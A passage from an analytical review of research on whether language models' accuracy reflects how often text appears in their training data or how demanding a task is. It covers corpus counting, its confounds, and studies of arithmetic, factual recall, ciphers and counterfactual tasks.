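One substitute is to count occurrences in another large body of text. This seems to work well for single words, since common words are common nearly everywhere. It is riskier for facts and long expressions, whose counts may depend on whether a corpus includes a particular website.

Web search result counts are easier to get but are a worse measure. Liu and colleagues point out in *OLMoTrace* that search engines may drop results for efficiency or profit and that they update continually, so their index isn't the text a model learned from.

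For people and places, researchers often use Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a subject occurs in training text. Page views measure how often readers look something up, which can differ from how much has been written about it. A new film star might have more views than a medieval king who appears in thousands of books. Page views also cover a whole subject rather than individual facts about it, so Hu and colleagues' test of scientists' fame could not rule out an effect of how often particular facts occur.

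Researchers can also use another language model's probability for a string in place of a count, as Prabhakar and colleagues did for their cipher answers. They often use the negative logarithm of this probability, called surprisal, which is high for an unexpected word. But surprisal depends on context as well as frequency. For example, "pepper" is very predictable after "salt and", though it is not an especially common word.

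In *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, Momen and Zarrieß (2026) studied 15,155 metaphorical words in context, with people's ratings of how novel each metaphor was. One fairly novel metaphor was "The arrested water shone and danced." They calculated each word's surprisal at 154 points in the training of the smallest Pythia model and compared it with how often the word had occurred in the text the model had been trained on by then.

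At the start of training, surprisal was only weakly related to word frequency. After 128 training steps, or about 268 million tokens, the rank correlation between surprisal and word rarity reached 0.95. By then, the model had learned little more than which words are common. The correlation then fell as the model learned to use context, and settled at about 0.60. Among fully trained Pythia models, the larger ones had even lower correlations.

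Surprisal from a good language model is therefore a rather poor substitute for a word count, and it becomes a worse one as the model improves. Surprisal predicted the novelty ratings best at the same early point, when it was almost a copy of word frequency. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.62 then and later fell to 0.45. A plain count of the words in the training text did slightly better, at 0.63. Someone who had looked only at surprisal might have concluded that novel metaphors are hard to predict in context, when the rarity of the words could explain most of the correlation.

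String probability is still useful for long answers, which appear too rarely in training text to count. But an effect of output probability could come from common words, familiar phrases or the answer making sense. If the string includes the question, as in "24 times 18 is 432", a strong model will give it a high probability partly because the model can multiply. The supposed measure of frequency then includes some of the ability it was meant to be compared with.

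Momen and Zarrieß also tried a ready-made list of word frequencies in general English and got much the same results as with counts from the Pile. This is somewhat reassuring about using other people's counts, at least for single words.

### What the counts get wrong

Even with the right corpus, a raw count may be the wrong measure because many documents are duplicates. Elazar and colleagues found that 139 million of the Pile's 211 million documents had at least one exact duplicate. These documents formed about 65 million groups, so keeping one copy from each would remove around 74 million documents. It isn't clear that researchers should remove them, because the Pile's makers repeated some sources on purpose and the model trained on the copies. But a thousand copies of one page probably teach a model less than a thousand different pages would.

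The published files may also differ from the text the model was trained on. For Olmo 3, Ai2 released both a pool of 9 trillion tokens and the mix of about 6 trillion that it drew from this pool. The mix repeats some of the better documents several times. A page in the pool might therefore have entered training several times or not at all. Counts from the raw web would be even less accurate, because developers filter out much of what they collect.

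Some training text isn't ordinary writing. Nearly 1% of the Pile's documents, or about two million, are exactly 8,194 characters long, and Elazar and colleagues traced them to a set of computer-generated maths problems cut to a fixed length. This matters for the multiplication question because the models that Razeghi and colleagues tested were trained on the Pile. A number's count there combines its uses in web pages with its uses in practice problems, so two equally common numbers may appear in different numbers of practice problems. The same issue arises with Olmo 3, whose mid-training data includes written-out reasoning.

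Most published counts leave out post-training data, which is a bigger gap. For OLMo 2's largest model, this data makes up 1.6 billion of 4.6 trillion tokens, or about 0.03%, so a count over all the data would barely reflect it. Yet the worked line about choosing 4 things from 10 came from the post-training data.

Reinforcement learning can also make items easier without changing how often their contents occur in the training text. Ai2 trained its Olmo 3 reasoning model for 21 more days on the same set of problems, and the model's AIME score rose by more than 5 points, according to Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement.

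### How a noisy count gives demand the credit

These counting errors add noise to the results. They can also make an effect of frequency look like an effect of cognitive demand, because common items tend to be simple.

Suppose that a test has 400 common items and 400 rare ones. The model gets 90% of the common items right and 50% of the rare ones, and demand makes no difference at all. However, 320 of the common items are simple and 80 are complex, while among the rare items it is the other way round. Now suppose that the count is wrong for a quarter of the items of every kind, so that it labels some common items rare and some rare items common. A researcher who sorts the items by these labels and by their demand would get this:

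| Label from the count | Simple items | Complex items |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 226 of 260 correct (87%) | 94 of 140 correct (67%) |
| Rare | 102 of 140 correct (73%) | 138 of 260 correct (53%) |

The true effect of frequency is 40 percentage points. If the researcher ignores demand and compares items only by label, the gap is 20 points (80% against 60%), so the errors have halved the measured effect. Controlling for demand reduces the measured effect to 14 points. Simple items also appear 20 points easier than complex ones with the same label, although demand has no effect.

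This happens because an item's simplicity is a clue to its true frequency. Among the items labelled rare, 80 of the 140 simple ones are really common, compared with only 20 of the 260 complex ones. Testing more items wouldn't help, since the same proportions would be mislabelled. Conversely, comparing a precise count with a careless rating of demand would overstate the role of frequency.

Knowing how often the count is wrong does help. In this example, an error rate of one in four halves the simple gap between the labels, so doubling the observed 20 points recovers the true 40. Researchers can estimate the error rate by checking a sample by hand, as Elazar and colleagues did for phone numbers by reading 100 random matches from each corpus. The same search method was right 94% of the time in RedPajama and 7% of the time in a corpus of image captions, so a rate from one corpus may not hold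 in another.

The example also assumes that errors are equally likely for simple and complex items, which is doubtful for exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested how well OLMoTrace could find the source of code after its variables had been renamed. It did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable, but fell well behind another method on snippets of more than 15. A longer test question can likewise be worded in more ways, and an exact search will miss more of them. Because longer questions are often more demanding too, demanding questions would look rarer than they are, and some of the effect of demand would be mistaken for an effect of frequency.

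## Correlations between training-text counts and accuracy

Much of the research that compares counts with accuracy goes back to a multiplication study by Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, whose final version is *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning* (2022). They tested GPT-J-6B and two smaller models on 10,000 multiplications and 10,000 additions of numbers below 100. They also tested seven conversions between units of time, such as hours to minutes, with up to 100 questions each. The prompts included up to 16 solved examples.

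To measure the effect of frequency, they ranked the numbers by their count in the Pile. They then took the model's average accuracy on the most common tenth and subtracted its accuracy on the least common tenth. For the time conversions, they counted how often the number appeared near the unit. These are some of GPT-J's results:

| Task | Examples in prompt | Accuracy | Gap, counting the number (with its unit, for time) | Gap, counting the answer as well |
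|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 25.5% | 69.2 points | 87.0 points |
| Addition | 2 | 80.6% | 29.2 | 44.5 |
| Addition | 16 | 83.9% | 17.9 | 22.4 |
| Minutes to seconds | 16 | 58.4% | 87.5 | 64.2 |
| Hours to minutes | 16 | 42.8% | 79.0 | 57.8 |
| Decades to years | 16 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The smaller models were less accurate, and most of their correct answers involved common numbers. Converting decades to years was the exception for GPT-J, probably because it only requires adding a zero to the end of the number.

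The gap between 24 and 23 described earlier comes from these tests. For instance, GPT-J correctly gave 432 for 24 times 18, but gave 462 instead of 414 for 23 times 18.

GPT-J might have memorized some products whole. To check this, Razeghi and colleagues removed the combinations of two factors and an answer that the model got right more than 85% of the time, assuming these were the most likely to be memorized. (Their introduction instead describes the removed combinations as frequent ones.) Accuracy on the remaining items still depended heavily on how common the numbers were. Removing the model's best items should, if anything, shrink the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers, so memorized products are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

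### Number size and answer length

A more serious problem for the frequency account is that small numbers are generally the most common and are also easier to multiply. With 100 numbers, the accuracy gap is between ten numbers and ten others, so it depends a lot on which numbers those are.

Suppose a model were insensitive to frequency and multiplied correctly whenever at least one factor was a single digit, and never otherwise. It would get 19% of the 10,000 products right, averaging 100% for each single-digit number and 10% for each larger one. The gap would be 90 points if all ten of the most common numbers were single digits, and 63 points if only seven were. GPT-J's gap of 69.2 points is therefore about what number size alone could produce.

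The length of the answer varies in the same way, since 3 × 7 has a two-digit answer and 93 × 87 has a four-digit one. Razeghi and colleagues didn't adjust for either, and they acknowledge that they may not have eliminated every confound. Their results suggest that the size of the numbers affects accuracy. In the preprint, where the second factor stopped at 50, they reported 35.9% accuracy with two examples, compared with 25.5% when the second factor went up to 99. But the numbers from 51 to 99 are probably rarer as well as larger.

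The contrast between 24 and 23 is better evidence that frequency matters, because the two numbers are nearly the same size and their products are about equally long. But it is only one pair, and 24 may also be easier to multiply by. Someone who knows the twelve times table can multiply by 12 and double the result, and there is no such shortcut for 23, which is prime.

The time conversions separate frequency from difficulty a little better. Converting hours to minutes always means multiplying by 60, so only one number varies, and 48 may well appear near "hours" more often than 31 does, even though it is larger. But each tenth contains only about ten questions, and small numbers are probably still overrepresented among the common ones.

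Razeghi and colleagues also found that the gap usually grew as they added examples to the prompt. They suggest that the examples direct the model toward patterns in its training data. I don't find this very convincing, since a gap has to grow when accuracy rises from near zero. When converting minutes to seconds, GPT-J got 1.3% right without examples, which left little room for a gap. For multiplication and addition, where accuracy was fairly stable from two examples onward, the gap was largest with two examples.

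### Documents that contain a fact

Factual questions avoid the problem of number size. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used two sets of them, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They compared the accuracy of the GPT-Neo models (up to 20 billion parameters) with counts from the Pile, and the accuracy of the BLOOM models (up to 176 billion) with counts from the English part of BLOOM's training corpus.

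The largest BLOOM model answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when about 10 training documents contained both the question's and the answer's entities, and over 55% when 10,000 did, a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase. The trend was similar for Natural Questions and for the other models.

These counts are noisy. When Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the matching documents, 33% had enough information to answer the question and another 27% had some relevant information.

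They also counted documents with only the question's entity or only the answer's. Both counts correlated with accuracy overall, but not among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. They concluded that the fame of Dante or Florence alone does not explain why models know where Dante was born. The conclusion is plausible, but accuracy on such rare facts is low, so fame had less variation to explain.

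Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured popularity by Wikipedia page views instead. They generated 14,000 questions from a database of facts, using a fixed template for each of 16 kinds of relationship, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. They tested ten models from the GPT-Neo, OPT and GPT-3 families on these questions. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer ranged from about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model to about 0.4 for the best GPT-3 model. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16% of the variation between questions.

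Page views are a reasonable substitute for counts of how often people and places are mentioned in training text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two measures for 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products, and found a strong correlation. The models' judgments of popularity were closer to the training-text counts than to page views.

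Facts that are common in one corpus tend to be common in others. Kandpal and colleagues compared the counts for TriviaQA questions in five corpora and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Counts from public text can therefore help researchers study models whose training text is secret. But the correlations also mean that if frequency determines difficulty, models trained on different web text should mostly fail the same questions, as they would if cognitive demand determined it.

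### Are rare facts harder for some other reason?

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are worse questions, with confusing wording or unreliable answer keys. They used Natural Questions, where five people had answered each question with the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them, and scored one person's answer against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, perhaps because these questions are simpler and the pages are shorter. So the answers to questions about rare facts are, if anything, more consistent.

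People were more accurate on rarer facts, but they were reading the answer from a page, so this doesn't show that rare facts are easy for people to remember. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models a paragraph containing the answer, the models' accuracy also fell as the number of documents rose, so rarity lowered the models' accuracy only when they had to rely on memory.

Topic could also contribute to the correlation, since medical questions may be both rarer and harder than questions about pop songs. Mallen and colleagues accounted for this by examining each kind of relationship separately, such as who directed a film. Questions about the same relationship have the same wording and require the same reasoning, but accuracy still rose with popularity for almost every relationship.

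The exceptions were mostly relationships where models could guess the answer. A name often reveals a person's nationality, and "red" is a decent guess for any question about color. For questions about which country something is in, accuracy was high and not clearly related to the subject's popularity. Such guesses probably still depend on frequency, but on that of the answer or of similar names rather than the subject's popularity.

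### Removing the documents

Kandpal and colleagues also tried to show that the relationship is causal. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a web corpus, and then trained a second one after removing about 30% of the corpus. To select the documents to remove, they chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts and deleted every document that contained both entities.

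The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but only slightly worse on questions that had few, which the first model already answered poorly. This is good evidence for the uncontroversial claim that models learn facts from documents that mention them. It is weaker evidence about how much each extra document helps, because the experiment removed all of a question's documents, not just some.

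The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues addressed this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted. I think looking at questions whose documents remained would have been more useful, because it would show how much of the drop came from the shorter training.

### Estimating causes without retraining

Retraining a model takes a lot of compute, so Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to estimate causal effects from existing models. They studied 32 BERT-type models, which fill in a missing word, and took their counts from Wikipedia and a corpus of books. A typical prompt was "Barack Obama was born in" followed by a blank. Every answer was one token long.

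Their method starts with a diagram of which factors they believe influence which others. If Z is a factor that affects both a supposed cause X and an outcome Y, the effect of setting X is

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

In words, you compare cases that have the same value of Z, then average the comparisons, weighted by how common each value is. The notation do(X) means that someone sets X rather than just observing it.

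Elazar and colleagues asked whether a model tends to fill the blank in a prompt with whatever appears most often in the same sentences as the subject. The browser Safari, for example, appears with Apple 269 times and with Google 256 times. For the same subject and prompt, they compared the most common partner with the next most common one. They adjusted for how often each pair appeared by grouping these counts into five broad ranges. They also included prompts with a different meaning, such as "Safari was sold to", where Apple is probably the wrong answer.

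BERT-base became 18.5 percentage points more likely to give an answer when that answer was the one found most often with the subject in the training text. The effect was 12.4 points when the answer was the one found most often with the prompt's wording, regardless of subject, and only 3 points when the exact sentence appeared in training. Loose associations therefore seem to affect these models' answers more than memorized sentences do.

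The outcome here is which answer the model gives, not whether it is right, so a strong association can raise or lower accuracy. Some of the 18.5 points could also come from learned facts. Apple makes Safari, and a model that had learned that fact would answer "Apple" when asked who makes Safari, regardless of the counts. Elazar and colleagues warn that their estimates would be biased if their diagram left out a factor that affects both the counts and the predictions, and they did not test how large that bias might be.

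### How well counts predict single facts

A strong trend across thousands of questions can still be a poor predictor of accuracy on any one of them. Jiang and colleagues tested 24 models on 12,671 facts covering 15 kinds of relationship. They worded each question in 20 ways and ran each wording 20 times. They compared a plain count of documents containing both terms with their corrected measure, which gives less weight to terms that are common everywhere.

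For GPT-J, the plain count explained 63% of the variation in accuracy and the corrected measure explained 86%. Adding the model's size to the formula raised the share explained by at most half a percentage point for any model. These percentages describe averages over groups of facts with similar values. For individual facts, the root mean squared error was still about 30 percentage points with the plain count and 28 with the corrected measure.

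High frequency also didn't guarantee correct answers. On the facts that scored highest on the corrected measure, the largest models in four families reached only 53% to 63% accuracy.

Jiang and colleagues list some facts for which the plain count is a very poor predictor of accuracy. A model placed the headquarters of the Hungarian sports club Csepel SC in Budapest 65.5% of the time, although only 172 passages mentioned both the club and the city. It completed "Paris is located in" with "Europe" only 4.3% of the time, although 3.8 million passages mentioned both. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to specificity, since "Paris" appears in so many other contexts.

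I suspect other explanations matter at least as much in these cases. Budapest is a good guess for any Hungarian club. A model that continues "Paris is located in" with "France" is right, but the scoring counts it as wrong unless "Europe" also appears in its response. Because this flaw in the answer key affects a very common fact, it would make the effect of frequency look smaller than it is.

Most of the models in these studies are also old. Even BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, averaged below 20% on Jiang and colleagues' facts. The frequency effect could be quite a bit larger or smaller in current models.

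### Facts compared with reasoning

The evidence that frequency affects accuracy is stronger for facts than for arithmetic, because researchers studying facts have controlled for more alternatives and have retrained a model. But facts are less useful for deciding between the two accounts. A model can only know where Dante was born if it has read it, so proponents of either account should expect it to know more about common subjects. It can work out 23 times 18 without having seen the answer, so a frequency effect in arithmetic would be much stronger evidence against the demand account. However, the arithmetic studies have not controlled for the size of the numbers.

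A fair comparison would apply one measure of frequency to several kinds of task. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) proposed distributional memorization, the correlation between the probabilities a model gives to outputs and how common those outputs are in its training data. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) defines a version that predicts each token from the longest preceding stretch of text that occurs in the corpus, then checks whether the model ranks the answer's tokens in the same order as these predictions do.

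Wang and colleagues found that a different count explained the models' behavior better. They took short phrases from a task's questions and answers and counted how often each pair appeared together in the corpus. This is close to counting documents that mention both Dante and Florence, but it also works for tasks without named entities. A low correlation would still not prove that a model reasons, because the model might be following a pattern that these pairs don't capture.

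In *Lexical Popularity*, Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) changed the words in test items to see how much models rely on vocabulary shared with their training text. They had expected to find this reliance in tasks that require using language for some purpose, such as those that need world knowledge, but they also found it, to a lesser extent, in tasks that only test grammar.

### Comparing training corpora instead of items

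All the item-level confounds disappear if the items stay the same and the training text changes. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models with 400 million to 3.4 billion parameters from scratch on four web corpora. They measured how well each corpus matched the vocabulary of a benchmark with

−Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

where Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are the word w, and P(w) is its share of the corpus. The result is in bits. If it falls by one bit, the benchmark's words are, on average, twice as common in the corpus.

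On all ten benchmarks, models tended to score higher when their training corpus matched the benchmark's vocabulary more closely. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, models trained on the older C4 corpus beat those trained on two newer corpora with a better reputation. C4 also matched HellaSwag's vocabulary better, but the corpora differ in many other ways, so vocabulary may not explain the difference in accuracy.

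Kim and colleagues therefore varied the match within one corpus at a time. They kept only the documents whose words best fit a group of seven benchmarks, and always trained on 70 billion tokens. In one corpus, accuracy on those benchmarks rose by about 14 points for each bit of improvement in the match, with a nearly perfect correlation across five levels of selection. In another, it rose by about 8 points per bit. But even strict selection improved the match in the second corpus by only 0.39 bits, and the smaller of two models gained 2.7 points in accuracy. Accuracy on four other benchmarks followed no consistent trend.

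Copied test items explain little of this. After removing documents that overlapped with the benchmarks and retraining, Kim and colleagues still found a gain of 3.4 points, compared with 4.1 originally. However, documents that share a benchmark's words probably share its topics and style too, so the models may have learned relevant facts or skills from them. The scoring method also favors a word-frequency effect, because it selects the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as text instead of having the model write an answer.

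The word match did not predict which corpus would be best for MathQA, an arithmetic benchmark, or for a grammar benchmark. This may be because word frequency matters less for these tasks, but models this small may also be too weak at arithmetic for a difference to show.

### When the context settles the meaning

Frequency might matter mainly when a question allows more than one answer. Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026), in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, studied this in seven models, using the words "may" and "must". "Alex must be at school" can mean that Alex is obliged to be there or that the speaker infers that he is. In general American English, "must" expresses obligation and similar meanings about 84% of the time, and "may" expresses possibility about 83% of the time.

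The study checked whether a model's internal representation of "must" was closer to typical examples of the correct meaning. On sentences without surrounding context, GPT-2 was right for 99% of the obligation uses but only 8% of the other uses. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia scored 98% and 19%. On different sentences, each with context written to make the meaning clear, GPT-2 scored 97% on both kinds of use and Pythia scored 93% on both.

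Those two sets differ in other ways, so it is fairer to compare the same sentences with and without context. In recordings of mothers talking to young children, adding up to five earlier utterances raised GPT-2's accuracy on the less common meaning of "must" from 26% to 75%. Its accuracy on the more common meaning fell from 80% to 69%. This fits the argument from Bayes' rule, since the priors matter most when the context favors neither meaning.

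RoBERTa, which also uses the words after "must", did well on both meanings even without earlier context. The pattern was also absent in four models trained on much less text, possibly because that text had too few examples for them to learn to distinguish the meanings. Başar and colleagues took the frequencies of the meanings from published studies of other text, because counting them in the training data would have meant labeling a huge number of sentences by meaning.

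Context also didn't remove every effect of frequency. Başar and colleagues found that the word "must" itself was still more predictable to the larger models in contexts that called for its common meaning, even though the context made either meaning clear.

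## Experiments that keep the procedure fixed and vary how common the text or task is

Reversing a list of words takes the same steps whether or not the words form a sentence. With a task like this, researchers can vary how common the text is while keeping the procedure fixed, which is hard to do with multiplication or trivia questions. Most of the eleven tasks in *Embers of Autoregression* work this way. McCoy and colleagues had models decode shift ciphers, reverse lists of words, translate to and from Pig Latin, swap misplaced articles with the word before them, form acronyms, count, sort, multiply, apply linear functions and replace each letter with its neighbor on a keyboard. The eleventh task, giving the birthdays of public figures, depends on memory.

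McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the 2023 preprint and added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 in the journal version. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for GPT-4 answering directly, without a chain of thought.

### Probable and improbable answers

To vary the probability of the answer, McCoy and colleagues started with 100 sentences from Global Voices, a news site. They used another language model, RoBERTa, to replace some words with unlikely but grammatical ones of the same length. Then they shuffled the words of the altered sentences, leaving the first and last in place. One sentence went through these stages:

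- Original: "Are they now building a bridge of their own?"
- Words replaced: "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"
- Shuffled: "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

For the cipher, they used GPT-2 to check that the three sets differed in probability as English but were about equally improbable once encoded. For acronyms, they used common words such as STOPPED and rare words such as GAMELIN as the answers.

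| Task | Most probable answers | Least probable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translating from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping articles | 83% | 2% |
| Decoding a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Forming an acronym | 76% | 67% |

The errors often went in the direction the frequency account predicts. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each original sentence to make it odd. In one example, the correct decoding was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", but GPT-4 answered with "own" instead of "owl". Both GPT models produced the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one.

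Counting tasks help separate the effect of a number's size from the effect of its frequency, which the multiplication studies couldn't do. McCoy and colleagues picked numbers that are at least twice as common in text as any number within two of them. They compared accuracy on lists of those lengths with accuracy on lists one or two items longer or shorter, so the average length was the same in both groups. GPT-4 did much better when the right count was a common number. In one example, it correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30 for a list of 29.

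A reasonable objection to the scrambled sentences is that they remove cues a person would use too. Someone decoding a cipher by hand who gets "bridge of their owm" will notice the slip and fix it. A scrambled sentence still has real words, but the words around a mistake no longer help to correct it. On this view, the improbable items demand more because the decoder has to get every letter right without that help.

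This objection is stronger for ciphers than for reversal, where every word is already readable and the model only has to copy the words in the opposite order. Yet GPT-4's accuracy fell more on reversal, by about 3.4 units in log-odds compared with 1.9 on the cipher. The 3.4 figure is imprecise because it depends on only a few errors among the ordinary sentences.

The article task has a different flaw, which is that a model can turn "In box the there was key a" into correct English by fixing the grammar, without following the instruction. The shuffled sentences have no grammar to fix, and GPT-4 sometimes rearranged them into something more sensible. The 83% may therefore overstate how well GPT-4 could do the task as described.

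### Probable inputs

Input probability had less effect, as McCoy and colleagues predicted. When GPT-4 encoded sentences by shifting each letter 13 places, it got 21% right for ordinary sentences and 11% for shuffled ones. They found no statistically significant effect on GPT-4 for reversal, Pig Latin or acronyms. The large effect was on questions about birthdays, where accuracy fell from 99% for the most frequently mentioned people to 23% for the least mentioned.

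With a shift of 13, encoding and decoding are the same function, because the alphabet has 26 letters and moving 13 places forward or back leads to the same letter. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and encoded only 21%. The same letter substitutions were evidently harder when the result was gibberish. A person might show some of this difference too, since they couldn't spot a slip in gibberish.

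### Common and rare versions of a task

McCoy and colleagues also kept the sentences ordinary and changed the task. They used C4 and the Pile to estimate how common each version of the task is, because OpenAI has not released GPT-4's training text.

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse alphabetical order: 32% |
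| Linear functions | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32: 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31: 0% |
| Encoding in Pig Latin | Most common ending: 42% | Rare ending: 23% |

GPT-4 scored 82% on shift ciphers with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but 2% with a shift of 2. Shifts of 1 and 3 are both common in writing about ciphers, the latter because Julius Caesar is supposed to have used it. The result is strong evidence for an effect of frequency, because if difficulty depended on the number of steps, the score for a shift of 2 would fall between the other two.

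However, frequency doesn't explain the whole pattern. In C4, 13 is by far the most common shift, but GPT-4 did worse on it than on 1 or 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may contain a different mix of forum posts and tutorials than C4 does. The larger number of steps in a shift of 13 would explain the result just as well.

Pig Latin moves the consonants at the start of a word to the end and adds "ay", so "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". Its variants differ only in what they add to words that start with a vowel: "and" can become "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". GPT-4 encoded words more accurately when the variant was more common. But McCoy and colleagues found only 148 relevant mentions in the Pile, eight of them for the rarest variant.

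The sorting task uses numbers as a control. In C4, "alphabetical order" is about 150 times as common as "reverse alphabetical order", whereas "ascending order" and "descending order" are similarly common. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%), so sorting backward isn't hard in itself. It could still be harder for words than for numbers, since people learn the alphabet in one direction.

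### Is the rare version more demanding?

Someone who has always formed acronyms from first letters has to resist that habit when asked to use second letters. Resisting a habit is a cognitive demand, so a rare version of a task could be harder even when its instructions are equally simple. Some of GPT-4's errors look like failures to resist a habit. When asked for the Pig Latin variant that adds "hay", it changed "in" to "inay" instead of "inhay".

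Cognitive demand and training-data frequency can each explain an error like that. Resisting the habit is a demand on the model when it answers, but the model has the habit because one ending is more common in its training text. A researcher who counts this resistance as a demand would need to rate it without looking at what is common in text. Otherwise, the demand explanation would depend on the frequency explanation.

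The linear functions are less open to this objection. Asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, GPT-4 answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula would have given 622.4. GPT-4's answer is close to 328 × 7/5, which is 459.2, as though it had multiplied slightly wrongly and left out the 31. This is only one example, but the two functions also require very similar arithmetic. GPT-4 still scored 44% on the common function and 0% on the rare one when McCoy and colleagues chose inputs that gave both functions the same answers.

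To test whether GPT-4 had simply memorized pairs of temperatures, McCoy and colleagues used inputs above 500 that weren't multiples of 10, which excludes 99.8% of the temperature conversions they found in a sample of C4. Telling GPT-4 that the task was a Celsius conversion still raised its accuracy considerably, although the numbers and the arithmetic hadn't changed. A sentence that said only to return an answer based on an input also raised accuracy considerably, and neither frequency nor demand obviously explains why.

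A shift of 13 has advantages over a shift of 12 that are unrelated to frequency. It is its own inverse, so a model that moves a letter in the wrong direction still gets the right answer. With a shift of 12, the same mistake gives a letter two places off. A shift of 13 also requires learning fewer facts, since 13 swapped pairs such as A and N cover the whole alphabet, and every example of encoding is also an example of decoding.

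Shifting letters in the wrong direction does no harm at a shift of 13, where both directions give the same letter, but this can't explain most of GPT-4's results with direct answers. GPT-4 also did well on shifts of 1 and 3, which lack this advantage, and scored below 3% on the 22 rarer shifts. To produce the gap between shifts of 13 and 12, it would have had to go the wrong way nearly every time. But even occasional slips could matter when models decode one letter at a time. If a model shifted 10% of letters the wrong way and made no other mistakes, it would correctly decode only 48% of seven-letter words at other shifts, compared with 100% at a shift of 13.

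### Decoding one letter at a time

Prabhakar and colleagues had GPT-4 write out each letter before giving the whole word, and checked how far it had moved each letter. At shifts of 20 to 23, it often moved letters the right number of places but in the wrong direction.

Their study used seven-letter strings, all two tokens long, in five groups from common words to nonsense. With 100 strings in each group and all 25 shifts, GPT-4 gave 12,500 answers. They then fitted a single logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a correct answer from five quantities:

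- the log probability of the answer, according to GPT-2
- the log probability of the encoded input
- how often the shift occurs in C4
- the size of the shift, *n*
- the smaller of *n* and 26 − *n*, which is the number of steps if the model takes the shorter way round the alphabet

All of these except input probability had a statistically significant effect (p < 10⁻¹⁵). GPT-4's accuracy therefore depended on both frequency and demand, which contradicts the strongest form of either account.

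Those p-values make the evidence on shift frequency look stronger than it is. The 12,500 answers cover only 25 shifts, and all 500 answers at each shift share the same frequency. Most of the common shifts are also short, so the evidence that frequency matters apart from simplicity depends heavily on the spike at 13, the one shift where direction doesn't matter.

More detailed results for shifts of 4 and 13 help here. For each set of 100 strings, Prabhakar and colleagues counted how often GPT-4 wrote all the letters correctly and how often it then gave the right word:

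| Shift | Answer | All letters right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Common word | 26 | 53 |
| 4 | Nonsense | 21 | 8 |
| 13 | Common word | 16 | 70 |
| 13 | Nonsense | 16 | 26 |

(They also write that final answers were generally less accurate than the letters would have been, which doesn't match these counts for common words.)

GPT-4 got the individual letters right about as often for nonsense strings as for common words. Almost all of the effect of probability came later, when it put the letters together. With common words, it often got some letters wrong but still wrote the right word. A person would do that too, but couldn't with nonsense strings, so this part of the gap is consistent with the objection about missing cues.

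But GPT-4 also gave wrong final answers after decoding every letter correctly. At a shift of 4, it did this for 14 of the 21 nonsense strings it had decoded correctly, compared with 7 of 26 common words. Copying seven letters from the lines above is about equally demanding whatever they spell, and a person would hardly need extra cues to do it. This is some of the best evidence that the probability of an answer affects accuracy apart from the demands of the task.

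If accuracy spiked at 13 because shifting a letter in the wrong direction gives the same result there, GPT-4 should have written more accurate letters at 13. The table shows that it wrote fewer correct sets of letters at 13 than at 4, yet gave more correct final answers. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that at 13 GPT-4 could also recall the answer directly from the encoded word and use it to correct a faulty chain. A comparison with 12 would be a better test, since both shifts take a similar number of steps and the letters at 12 might have been even less accurate.

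GPT-4's arithmetic was good enough for these ciphers. When Prabhakar and colleagues had it do the same shifts on sequences of numbers, its accuracy was nearly perfect, compared with an average of 32% on letters. Another prompt listed each letter's position in the alphabet and had GPT-4 convert letters to numbers and back. This improved its accuracy, but accuracy still spiked at a shift of 13.

### Addition in other bases

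*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules of eleven familiar tasks and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on the altered versions. For example, the models had to run a version of Python that numbers list items from 1, or judge whether chess openings were legal if knights and bishops swapped starting positions.

The clearest case is two-digit addition in base 10 and base 9. In base 9, you carry when a column reaches nine. 35 + 46 is 81 in base 10 but 82 in base 9, because 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 1,000 problems in each base and checked that it understood the base by asking it which number comes after a given one.

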